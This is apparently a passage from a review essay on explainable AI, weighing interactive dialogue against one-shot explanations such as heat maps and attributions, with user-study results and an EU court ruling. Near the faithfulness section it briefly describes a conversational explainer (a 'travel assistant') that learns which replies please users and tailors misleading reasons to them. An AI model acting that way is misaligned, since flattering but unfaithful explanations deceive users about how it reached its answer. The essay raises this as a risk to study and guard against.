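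The most relevant experiment in the review is Berry and Broadbent's from 1987, a simulated task in which people chose tests for river pollutants and worked out which factory was responsible. A program recommended tests, with explanations written by people. Some participants received a general explanation, while others could ask why and get a further, local one. Those who got answers to "why" continued to do better in later trials without help, as did those who received an explanation and also had to reason aloud. The result favours letting users ask, but it is hard to separate the benefit of asking from that of being told more, and reasoning aloud seems to have had the same benefit.

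### Did the 2010s repeat the 1970s?

Mueller and colleagues also divided explanation systems into three generations. The first included systems like MYCIN, the second consisted of more interactive systems from the mid-1980s onwards, and the third began in the mid-2010s with neural networks. They thought the third was repeating the first, because it again tried to expose a system's inner workings and ignored what users knew and wanted.

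The reviewers expected explanation to be harder for the third generation, because a neural network has no readable rules to display. Its explanations might therefore not even meet the standard that researchers had found inadequate in the early 1980s. The reviewers predicted that the field would have to relearn the lessons of the second generation.

The two generations are more alike in what they left out than in what they showed. MYCIN printed the rule it had used, whereas a map from guided backpropagation may have little to do with what the network learned. Letting users ask questions about the map would not fix that.

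Mueller's team also noticed that third-generation researchers often explain networks to each other by comparison. They cover part of an image, remove a layer or train the same network on different data, and see what changes. They could investigate one question after another, while the users of their heat maps got a single picture.

### What people do when they explain

Studies of people explaining things to each other should be a firmer basis than a list of references. Some of the review team had already argued for a broader view of the evidence in *Explaining explanation, part 2* (Hoffman, Mueller and Klein, 2017), which surveyed research on the many ways people reason about causes and argued that this research exposed myths behind philosophical, psychological and computational work.

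In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things to Others*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) then derived two models from their archive of 73 cases. One covers global explaining, and the other covers local explaining, which deals with a device that has acted in a surprising way. They concluded that explaining is more than offering a statement. The explainer also considers what the learner knows and how things look to the learner, then checks whether the learner is satisfied.

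Surprise triggers local explaining, which fits Alam's finding that explanations mattered when a diagnosis was changing. Checking whether the learner is satisfied is more of a problem, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex things. Rozenblit and Keil showed this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. Explainers naturally stop when the learner seems satisfied, but the learner may still have misunderstood.

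Klein and colleagues also concluded that their cases contradicted several beliefs about how explaining happens and what helps people learn. Other research has questioned the common belief that simpler explanations are better. In laboratory studies, people preferred explanations with a single cause and wanted disproportionately more evidence before they accepted a complex one. But when people rated real explanations from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and other online sources, simplicity did not predict which ones they considered good. They preferred explanations that gave more of the causal mechanisms. Preferences in a simplified task may therefore be a bad guide to what people want when the subject is complicated, though people's ratings do not show whether they understood the explanations.

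Some experienced explainers get no reply from their audience. Dodge and colleagues (2018), whose study Mueller and colleagues describe at length, transcribed ten videos in which 16 commentators explained tournament matches of the strategy game StarCraft. The commentators told viewers what was happening, what might happen next, and why a player had or had not done something, and they tried to anticipate viewers' questions. They worked in pairs and talked to each other, while the viewers could only listen.

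Dodge and colleagues assumed that these commentators were expert explainers but did not test this. If they were right, people who know their subject and their audience can explain well without feedback, at least when the audience shares a background and most viewers have the same questions. A bank that writes to a million applicants would find it much harder to anticipate their questions.

### The moves in 398 dialogues

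Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied what people do from one turn of a dialogue to the next. They used grounded theory, in which researchers label short pieces of text, group the labels and build a model from the groups instead of starting with a hypothesis. This produced 18 labels, such as "why question", "explanation" and "counter argument", which they applied to 398 dialogues.

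| Source of the transcripts | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Journalists interviewing various people | 88 |
| Journalists interviewing Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister | 30 |
| Judges questioning chatbots in the 2016 Loebner Prize contest | 68 |
| People explaining things to the chatbot ELIZA | 17 |
| "Ask me anything" sessions on Reddit | 50 |
| Cases before the US Supreme Court | 145 |

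In the resulting model, a dialogue begins with a question or an argument. The explainer either asks what the question means or gives an explanation. The questioner can then accept the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the dialogue, in which one side makes a point and the other agrees or counters it. The two may then go back to explaining. A question about a new topic starts a new dialogue.

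A typical dialogue contained several questions, several explanations and several acknowledgements, which is fair evidence that explaining takes more than one turn. The evidence for mutual adjustment is weaker, because in all six types of dialogue explainers most often asked no clarifying questions. Explainers also did not examine whether the questioner had understood, a stage that Walton had included in his theoretical model. Madumal and colleagues pointed out that their transcripts omit nods and other silent signs, and they expected lessons or oral examinations to look different. Even so, their explainers checked less than the process view would suggest.

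The choice of sources may account for some of this. A Supreme Court judge who questions a lawyer is often testing an argument, a journalist usually asks on behalf of an audience, and a politician may not want to be fully understood. The collection includes few people trying to work out why a machine did something strange.

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) then turned the model into formal rules and tested it with 14 people at one university, who played a computer version of the board game Ticket to Ride. Players compete to build railway routes between cities, so it helps to know what the opponent is planning. A software agent predicted the opponent's plans from their moves and eye-tracking data, and a heat map on the player's screen showed where the opponent was looking. The player could discuss the predictions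 with the agent in a chat window, where a hidden researcher put them into words.

In one exchange, the agent said that the opponent was looking at the route from Duluth to Omaha and would try to extend it to Kansas City. The player asked about Pittsburgh, got an answer, and then objected that the opponent was going to El Paso. The agent agreed, because the opponent was now looking at El Paso, and described his probable route. The player had a heat map throughout and argued with the agent about what it meant.

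Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the rules. The other five broke them because moves overlapped, for instance when a player acknowledged an explanation, asked a follow-up question and started an argument without waiting for a reply. The result is less impressive than it looks, because the hidden researcher followed the same rules and supplied half of every conversation. Madumal and colleagues tested whether people would keep to the pattern with a machine, but not whether discussing the predictions helped players understand them better or win more often.

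### Knowledge transferred or built together

Tim Miller worked on both studies, which start from a distinction in his own survey, published in a journal the same year as the review by Mueller's team. Miller drew on philosophy, cognitive science and social psychology. His four main conclusions were that everyday explanations are contrastive, that people select a few causes from many in a biased way, that causes matter more to them than probabilities, and that explaining is social. He also reported that most researchers had abandoned both Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive model and Harold Kelley's later statistical model as theories of everyday explanation.

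Miller considers the social process of explanation complete when the other person has enough information to understand the causes of an event. He separates this process from the mental work of finding those causes, a division that computer scientists can conveniently use in their own work. One program could calculate what influenced an output, perhaps with a feature attribution, and another could discuss the result with the user.

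A group of linguists, psychologists and computer scientists wants to go further and treat explanation as "co-construction", in which the user helps determine both what needs explaining and how to explain it. In their view, adapting an explanation to someone's expertise or personality beforehand is not enough, because what the person understands, and wants to understand, changes during the conversation.

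Suppose a program advises a woman looking for work to take an unusual combination of courses. She may want a justification so that she can challenge the advice, or she may accept it and want to know what to do next. If the courses would prepare her for work in health services, she may learn something about that field and then have questions she could not have asked at the beginning. A well-chosen answer to a clearly stated question should usually be enough on Miller's account, but often won't be on the co-construction account, because her first question was only a first attempt to find out what she needed to know.

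Monitoring and scaffolding guide such a conversation. In monitoring, each partner watches the other for signs of understanding or confusion. Scaffolding is a term from research on how adults help children. The adult gives just enough help for the child to manage something slightly too difficult to do alone, and withdraws it as the child improves. For example, parents demonstrating an action make larger movements when they see the child's attention drifting. The child contributes by showing how much help it needs.

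One can write the explainer's problem at time t as a gap:

Δ( G(t), M(t) )

Here G(t) is what the explainer wants the user to understand, and M(t) is the explainer's estimate of what the user understands now. The estimate changes as the user learns or misunderstands something. The goal can change too, for instance when the woman turns out to want practical guidance rather than a justification. In the model by Chandra's team, Alice also estimates what Bob believes, but her goal is fixed and she speaks only once. That model does produce numbers, whereas the co-construction account does not specify how to calculate the gap, which signals reveal understanding or how an explainer should react to them, so it makes few testable predictions so far.

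The best evidence for monitoring comes from an experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, in which one person told another how to build Lego models. When the instructions were taped, so that neither person could monitor the other, pairs made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. This study has the comparison group that the archive of 73 cases lacks, and taped instructions are close to a pure one-shot explanation. But the builders only had to place bricks correctly, not understand why something had happened, so the same ratio can't be assumed for explanations of loan decisions.

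### From people to machines

The studies of people are relevant to heat maps only if machines should explain things to people as people do to one another. Mueller and colleagues say AI researchers have recognised this since the 1980s, and hold that the criteria for a good explanation are the same whether it comes from a computer or a person. Madumal and colleagues argue that because people attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to artificial agents, they will probably look for familiar kinds of explanation from them too. They add that it is easier to adapt the machine to people than to adapt people to the machine.

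But people may expect a kind of explanation that doesn't help them. The review's hypotheses include many human failings, such as believing explanations that have gaps in their reasoning, favouring a single cause, and overestimating the likelihood of events that would make a simple explanation more plausible. A machine that closely imitated human explainers could exploit these failings without anyone intending it to. Mueller and colleagues warned in 2021 that the factors that make an explanation persuasive can also convince users to trust an untrustworthy system.

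People also behave differently with machines. In the transcripts that Madumal and colleagues coded, people almost never gave chatbots any background to their questions, though they tended to give it to other people, and they hardly ever argued with chatbots. This difference is serious because arguing was how questioners challenged an explanation they didn't accept. Still, the chatbots were ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, and contest entries, one of which used unrelated questions to hide its weaknesses. The Ticket to Ride players did argue with their agent, which could follow what they said. Howley and colleagues, however, found that students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher, and the students may have done so because they felt less pressure to show that they had understood.

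Another mismatch is that Klein and colleagues were particularly interested in people who explain complex devices to other people. The closest parallel is an engineer who explains a classifier to a colleague, not a classifier that explains itself. These cases could equally support the conclusion that users need a knowledgeable person to talk to, which is what the 18 professionals interviewed by Hoffman and Mueller's group had said they needed.

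Machines can also do things that no human explainer can. Mueller and colleagues describe letting a user return a system to an earlier state and rerun a case with one feature changed, or train an untrained copy of the system on different data and see the result. Users with such tools might need less conversation than the studies of people suggest, although the reviewers caution that exploring individual cases may not give users a general understanding of a system.

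Results from people using machines make the inference less important. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* is a retrospective by one of the teams in DARPA's programme. The team began by explaining image systems with saliency maps, English sentences and lists of feature names. Showing these alongside the system's answers had limited positive effects, for example in teaching people to identify bird species. Many of the other teams were getting better results when users interacted with explanations, so the team changed its approach, much as the 2019 review had predicted. However, the teams had built different systems for different tasks, and interacting with an explanation may just mean changing an input and watching the result, with nothing resembling a conversation.

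## What the claim implies for explanations delivered once

Heat maps and attribution charts usually give users no way to reply. If Mueller and colleagues are right that being an explanation depends partly on the user, this seems to count against such displays, but the argument needs several further steps:

1. Whether some material explains a system to a user depends on the user's beliefs, situation and goals as well as on the material.
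2. These differ between users and change as a user learns.
3. The designers of a one-shot explanation settle its form before they know how a particular user will react to it.
4. The same map or chart will therefore explain the system to some users and not to others, and nobody can tell which from the map alone.
5. A question or misreading is evidence of what the user has not understood, and an explainer who receives it can try something else.
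6. Users will therefore usually understand a system better if they can reply to its explanations.

### Never, sometimes or usually

If explanation is a joint activity, one could conclude that a one-shot output is never an explanation. A designer who believed this would stop making heat maps. One could instead conclude that the output is a candidate explanation that sometimes succeeds, in which case a designer would test heat maps on the intended users. A third possible conclusion is that interaction usually helps, which would lead a designer to run those tests and also give users a way to reply.

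Steps 1 to 4 support only the conclusion about candidates. The claim that one-shot outputs are never explanations even conflicts with step 1. Whether an output explains depends partly on the user, and an output produced without knowing the user will sometimes reach someone with the right knowledge and purpose, such as the developer who spots "Posting" on LIME's list.

*In Terms of Explainability* defines a single explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding, which leaves open whether one explanation is enough. The paper also reports some consensus that in most cases it isn't. This definition is more useful than one that reserves the word "explain" for exchanges between two parties. The narrower definition could be used to defend "never", but it would also mean that no textbook or letter explains anything, and it would give a developer no reason to expect users of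 heat maps to do worse.

Step 6 does not follow from the steps before it without further assumptions. Users have to notice that they are confused and ask, which Dave did not do when the handouts were missing. The system has to interpret the question correctly and have something better to offer. The exchange also must not mislead people who had understood the first explanation. One can write the change in the share of users who understand as

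(1 − p) · a · r − p · h

where p is the share who understand the one-shot explanation, a is the share of the others who ask about it, and r is the share of those who then understand the reply. The last letter, h, is the share of users who had understood at first but whom the exchange leads astray.

Suppose p is 0.6, a and r are both 0.5, and h is 0.1. Interaction then gains 10 percentage points and loses 6. If the one-shot explanation already works for 90% of users and nothing else changes, interaction gains 2.5 points and loses 9. These numbers are invented, but they show that replies can help most when a single explanation fails many people, as it may with a varied audience. They also show that "usually" is a claim about how people and systems behave, so a definition of explanation can't settle it.

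### What the reviewers asked of designers

Several of the reviewers based advice on the claim. Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2021 that developers should build explanatory systems rather than explanations, because the raw output of an algorithm is rarely useful by itself. They recommended adding instructions, comparisons, tutorials and displays that users can explore. A designer could provide most of these without any conversation.

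They also held that explanation is "never a 'one-off'", but their reasons mostly concern change over time. Users of a system that keeps learning will want to know how the algorithm has changed and whether the new data are valid. A system could also keep track of what a user has learned and leave it out of later explanations until something changes. A series of well-timed notices would meet these needs even if users could not reply to them.

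Four of the five reviewers, joined by Tim Miller, returned to the principle in 2023 and applied it to many, but not all, XAI systems. They added that users may want to revisit an earlier case or test the system on cases they have made up. They also turned the DARPA model's chain of effects into a loop in which users work with the system, refine their mental models based on what happens, and resume work with a better idea of what to expect. The performance that counts is the combined performance of the user and the system.

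A heat map is still one of the things users reason from in that loop. The revision therefore supports studying what users do with the map rather than removing it.

Early XAI systems often kept a panel of reasons permanently on the screen, such as a saliency map or a list of key features. The 2023 group was unsure whether such a panel worsens people's performance by filling space with information they seldom need. It may be hard for an algorithm to predict when a user will want an explanation, so Mueller and colleagues had suggested letting users request one. A button that opens the saliency map would be enough, and the map itself would not have to change.

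### Heat maps on the Scorecard

The Scorecard ranks explanations by how much they support self-explanation, and it places heat maps just above no explanation. It has changed since 2021. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with seven levels above a null level. The right-hand column shows this version applied to the husky classifier.

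| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Null | Nothing to reason from | The label "Siberian husky" |
| 1. Surface features | What the system looked at | A heat map |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Correctly labelled huskies |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Other dogs labelled "husky" |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | A rule that separates huskies from other breeds |
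| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | The part of the rule that those dogs also satisfied |
| 6. Exploration | What would change the result | The same photograph with different ears |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system | Feedback that improves the classifier and its explanations |

The order of the levels rests on judgement. The 2021 version ranked examples of failures above the system's reasoning and put diagnoses of failures at the top. The changes came from discussions with developers and attempts to score real systems, not from measurements of what users had learned at each level.

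Three of the researchers used the new version to score 34 systems from the recent literature. Two of them agreed on only about half the scores at first, and the team reached full agreement after several rounds of discussion and changes to the definitions. Levels 1 and 6 were the most common, and two systems reached Level 7. Early in the DARPA programme, five of the eleven teams' systems had offered nothing above Level 1.

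Each system got the score of its best feature, so systems with heat maps didn't always score low. One object classifier showed a map for "bird" next to a map for "person", with a probability for each. The classifier scored 3 because users could see what it had confused but not why. Displays that compare several maps can qualify for Level 6.

A program for loan decisions also scored 6. It printed sentences such as one stating that an applicant who earned $30,000 would have got the loan with an income of $45,000. She could read that sentence in a letter and never use the system. Only Level 7 requires the user to send anything back. The Scorecard is therefore mostly a guide to producing better candidate explanations, and designers who deliver everything at once can make many of its improvements.

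One objection to treating explanation as a joint activity is that a static map can support self-explanation. Hoffman and colleagues agree that users can form hypotheses from surface features and successful cases, and they value failures because failures let users reject a hypothesis. Suppose someone sees heat maps for ten correctly labelled huskies, and most of the maps highlight the snow. She may suspect that the classifier relies on snow. If she then sees a terrier in the snow labelled "husky", she has further evidence without anyone answering a question.

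If a user sees only the classifier's successes, she may simply come to trust it, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that this trust may be misplaced. A related problem is that the Scorecard's levels rank kinds of information, not their accuracy. A map from guided backpropagation therefore belongs at Level 1 with any other heat map, even though it may have little to do with what the network learned.

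### What a highlighted word leaves out

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) call an explanation successful if it leaves the user with a coherent mental model, one that nothing the system does later contradicts. They then use research on how people make sense of behaviour to work out what an explanation has to contain.

In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so it drove too fast, and a bump in the road then threw it off course. People who hear this story look for the things in the world that affected how the car interpreted the situation, here the sign and the debris. They also want to know what that interpretation was, in this case a road with a limit of 50 km/h. The bump is an outside cause because it contributed to the crash without affecting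 the car's interpretation. People also compare the crash with an alternative, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

Feature attributions give only part of an explanation. Suppose a program classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the attribution highlights "Mexican". The user learns that the word mattered, but not whether the program treats it as a country or a kind of food, or whether the relevant comparison is "Best Indian" or "Best fish". If she guesses wrong, the program will eventually do something she doesn't expect.

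Jacovi and colleagues found gaps in all four common types of method they examined, including programs that write out their reasons in English. If such a program labels an animal a carnivore and outputs the reason "because it has whiskers", the user will probably assume that it detected the whiskers in the photograph, but it may have misclassified blades of grass as whiskers. Putting an explanation into words does not by itself complete it, so a chatbot will not necessarily solve the problem.

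Their remedy is to give a more complete account and let users test it. A user who finds a contradiction can then revise her mental model and try again, so the contradiction isn't a failure. But they use "interactivity" mainly to mean questioning the system about further cases. For example, the user could type "Best fish I've ever had!" and look at the result. This takes several turns, but the program needs no representation of her beliefs, so the exchange falls well short of two parties adjusting to each other.

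Coherence also depends on how hard someone looks for contradictions. A user who tries two more reviews and finds no surprises has a coherent mental model so far, but it may still be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough. They analyze what imagined users might conclude, so they identify likely misunderstandings but don't measure how often they occur.

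### Faithfulness does not depend on the reader

Jacovi and colleagues treat faithfulness as useful for a successful explanation but not necessary. Many developers would object that whether a map correctly describes a network does not depend on who looks at it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), two members of the same team, Jacovi and Goldberg, had earlier made a strong case for separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

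Researchers can test a heat map over a text without any readers. If the map is faithful, deleting the words it ranks highest should change the model's output a great deal, and keeping only those words should leave the output much the same.

Good results from users don't show that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented heat map that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the map never reflects the model's reasoning. They could even form a coherent mental model from it, since the rule "punctuation means a mistake" would continue to hold.

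This is a serious problem for anyone who defines a good explanation by its effect on the user. It does not refute step 1, which concerns whether a user comes to understand something. Faithfulness concerns whether her resulting beliefs about the model are true, and an explanation can fail on either count. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. They suggest this may be the worst case, because the judge will act on a false account of the model's reasoning.

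A more radical objection is to the wording of step 1. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, and that theories of explanation made specially for them are unnecessary and unsuccessful. They considered four established accounts from the philosophy of science, including Hempel's. According to the summary of their argument by Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, what makes something an explanation on these accounts does not depend on how complex it is or how complex the thing it explains is. A derivation of one output from millions of weights could then explain that output even if no human could follow it.

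Defenders of the process view can accept how Erasmus and colleagues use the word "explanation". If step 1 says only that whether material *helps a user understand* a system depends partly on the user, the later steps still follow. The defenders could then no longer complain that developers misuse the word when they apply it to a chart, but this would hardly matter to the loan applicant, who still wouldn't know what to change.

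Faithfulness matters even more once users can reply, because an explainer that sees their reactions can learn what pleases them. The travel assistant did this with David when it gave him reasons based on his own remarks. A heat map fixed in advance can mislead people, but it can't be tailored to one person's wishes during use. In the formula above, this danger makes h larger, and users may not notice because they may like the misleading replies best.

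The obvious safeguard is to let the user's replies affect which facts the system presents and how it words them, while separate tests determine what it may present as fact. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to measure faithfulness in degrees would help. They think any readable explanation must leave something out, so every method will fail a strict yes-or-no standard. A saliency map might still be faithful enough for a particular task or group of similar inputs, and a conversational system could use it only in those cases.

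### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, doubts that explaining a recommendation is the best way to help somebody decide. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives you an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence never gives an answer, but asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against that option and any alternative you propose. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, and three chose Bluster. He argues that explainable AI has mostly acted like Bluster.

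Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI, and illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. A standard system would name one of seven conditions and perhaps add a heat map. Miller's prototype narrows the seven to three and lets the doctor choose which to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, it lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). She can then examine melanoma in the same way.

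One method for calculating such evidence is the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, it is

W = log( P(e | h) / P(e | not h) )

If bleeding were four times as common with the carcinoma as without it, its weight would be +2, the base-2 logarithm of 4. If itching were half as common with the carcinoma as without it, its weight would be −1. Unlike many heat maps, these weights show the doctor whether each finding counts for or against a hypothesis, and which hypothesis that is.

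The proposal also changes what the system explains. With a recommendation, the doctor has to work out why the machine gave its answer. With evaluative AI, she works out why the patient has these symptoms, which is what she wanted to know. Miller keeps feature importance as one source of evidence, so the calculation behind a heat map could still be used, even if not in its usual role. He also still sees a use for existing methods in regulation, scientific discovery and decisions that organisations make in very large numbers.

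His argument rests partly on research into how experts decide. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on an initial diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that only gives evidence for its own recommendation does little to help users find evidence against it.

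Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, accepts that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations but considers the effort worthwhile when the stakes are high and there is time. Experiments in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that an approach based on weight of evidence led to more accurate decisions than recommendations did, though people were slightly more likely to disregard good advice.

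Evaluative AI fits the process view in one respect, because it begins with what the user is thinking. But the doctor's only input is her choice of hypothesis, so a sheet printed in advance could present the same evidence for all seven conditions. If the sheet worked as well as the screen, the benefit would come from the kind of evidence rather than the exchange.

### What a court can check

Auditors and courts need a fixed record, which is a good reason to keep an explanation on file, but that record need not be what the applicant reads. A bank could store the model version, the applicant's data, the reference point, the computed attributions and a transcript of any conversation. An auditor could then check each reply against the stored results. This would still be harder than comparing standard letters, because two applicants who ask different questions will get different answers, and the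 auditor will have to distinguish this from unequal treatment.

European law already expects such an explanation to be both accurate and understandable. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about its judgment in case C-203/22, describes how a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that enabled her to understand and challenge the decision.

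The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection site. A plausible account of credit scoring in general would not be enough. According to the legal commentary site Mondaq, the Court also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

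SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the Court also said it could be appropriate, for example, to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Our loan applicant needed this information and could not get it from her Shapley values. A bank could put it in a letter, so a one-shot explanation might well satisfy the Court if it answers the right question. A bar chart of attributions with no further comment seems much less likely to do so.

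The case concerned data protection and trade secrets, so it does not settle what Article 86 of the AI Act requires.

### What experiments can test

Each reading of the claim predicts something different about users, and so do the triggers and the danger of pleasing replies.

| Claim | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot outputs never explain | A map against no map | Some users understand the system better with the map |
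| They are candidates that sometimes succeed | The same map for users with different knowledge and tasks | It helps all of them equally, or none |
| Interaction usually helps | Users who can reply against users who can't | Both groups predict the system's behaviour on new cases equally well |
| Interaction helps most when users differ | Varied users against users with the same background and question | The advantage is no larger for the varied group |
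| Explanations work best after a trigger | Explanations on request, or after a surprise, against a permanent display | The permanent display works as well or better |
| Replies can please and mislead | Conversations based on faithful and on unfaithful evidence | Users reject the unfaithful replies and rely on the system no more than they should |

The comparison between users who can and can't reply has to separate the benefit of asking from the benefit of being told more, which was hard to do in Berry and Broadbent's experiment. An experimenter can do this by pairing participants, so that one asks the system questions and the other reads everything the first was told, all at once, without being able to ask. If the person who asked can predict the system's next mistakes better, the amount of information can't explain the advantage. Another group could ask questions but get prepared answers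 that ignore what they already know, to show whether it matters that the explainer adapts. In every group, the experimenter would have to measure what people can predict or decide correctly, since the travel assistant would score well on satisfaction ratings.

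## Tests of saliency maps and attributions on users, 2018 to 2026

In a typical experiment on fixed explanations, one group sees a system's output with a heat map, a chart or highlighted words, and another sees only the output. Researchers may then measure how good people's decisions are, how often they follow bad advice, how well they can predict the system's next output, or how well they think they understand the system.

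These measures can give different results for the same explanation. If highlighted words make people follow advice more often, their decisions will improve where the advice is right and get worse where it is wrong, and average accuracy may hardly change. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, lists 13 studies that measured overreliance and eight that measured the opposite mistake of ignoring correct advice.

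### Do people make better decisions?

The newest pooled evidence is encouraging, but it comes from studies of people working with generative AI, not from tests of heat maps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 such papers and extract 1,955 results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

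Vaccaro's team excluded experiments with simple predictive models, so a bank can't use the result to decide whether to send applicants SHAP values. The result also comes from comparing different experiments, and those in which the AI explained itself may have differed in other ways, such as their tasks. The team did not correct for the number of characteristics they examined, and they present the finding as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

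An earlier meta-analysis by the same team, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is closer to the subject. It covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before generative AI dominated the field. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| | With an explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 142 | 228 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.62 | +0.65 |
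| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and the 2024 paper suggested that researchers might give them less attention. But the analysis pooled all kinds of explanation, so some may have helped and others done harm even though the average effect was close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on things like the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

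Earlier reports had been more optimistic. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in most of the experiments where explained advice had helped people, the AI alone had performed better than people using its advice. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that highlighted suspicious words, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Participants would have done best by copying every answer, so an explanation could have looked helpful simply by making people more likely to accept the AI's answers.

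Bansal's team therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that copying the AI would not be enough to raise people's accuracy. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each version of each task had about 100 participants. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was a set of words that LIME had identified as important, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

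On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when the words behind its answer were also highlighted. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone, on any of the three tasks. Confidence is a demanding baseline because it already helps people catch many of the AI's mistakes, but it is the right one for a designer who could easily show the score.

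On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, two opposite effects that were hidden in the averages. On the book reviews, however, the highlighted words improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see those mistakes themselves.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which gave evidence for the AI's second choice when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed less often with low-confidence advice, but their final decisions did not improve significantly. To benefit from doubting the AI, they also had to be able to find the right answer without it.

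*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested highlighting and written reasons separately. Tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions, and an AI's suggestions were wrong in some cases. In those cases, people who received suggestions made more mistakes than a control group that received none. Adding written reasons increased overreliance further (p = 0.004), while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect (p = 0.48). Highlighting was the safer format here, but this may be because people paid little attention to it.

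Contradictory results like these are common in user studies of whether explanations improve trust, usability, understanding or performance, according to a 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025).

### Can people tell when the system is wrong?

Developers often hope that a strange-looking map will alert users to a mistake. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 people in 19 studies, using Grad-CAM and three other kinds of visual explanation. Many of the photographs showed birds, whose species most people can't identify. The researchers also hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

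In one test, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps, they accepted 72% of correct predictions about birds and 67% of incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues interpreted this as confirmation bias. But no group made the same judgements without a map, so we can't tell how much of the trust came from the maps and how much from a general tendency to agree.

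A second test avoided this problem. Users saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own map, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Grad-CAM maps of birds | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the correct species | 71% | 26% |
| Picked the species the network had chosen | 69% | 54% |

When the network was wrong, participants did no better than chance at finding the correct species, but they still identified the network's choice about half the time. The maps evidently gave them some information about the network, but not about whether to believe it.

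*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for altering some explanations before showing them. The criticism mainly concerns methods that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, and hardly applies to a test in which people pick one of four Grad-CAM maps.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company, whereas the participants in HIVE knew little about it. Each explored a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000. Five had charts of SHAP values. The other six had charts of a generalized additive model, which is simple enough to inspect directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

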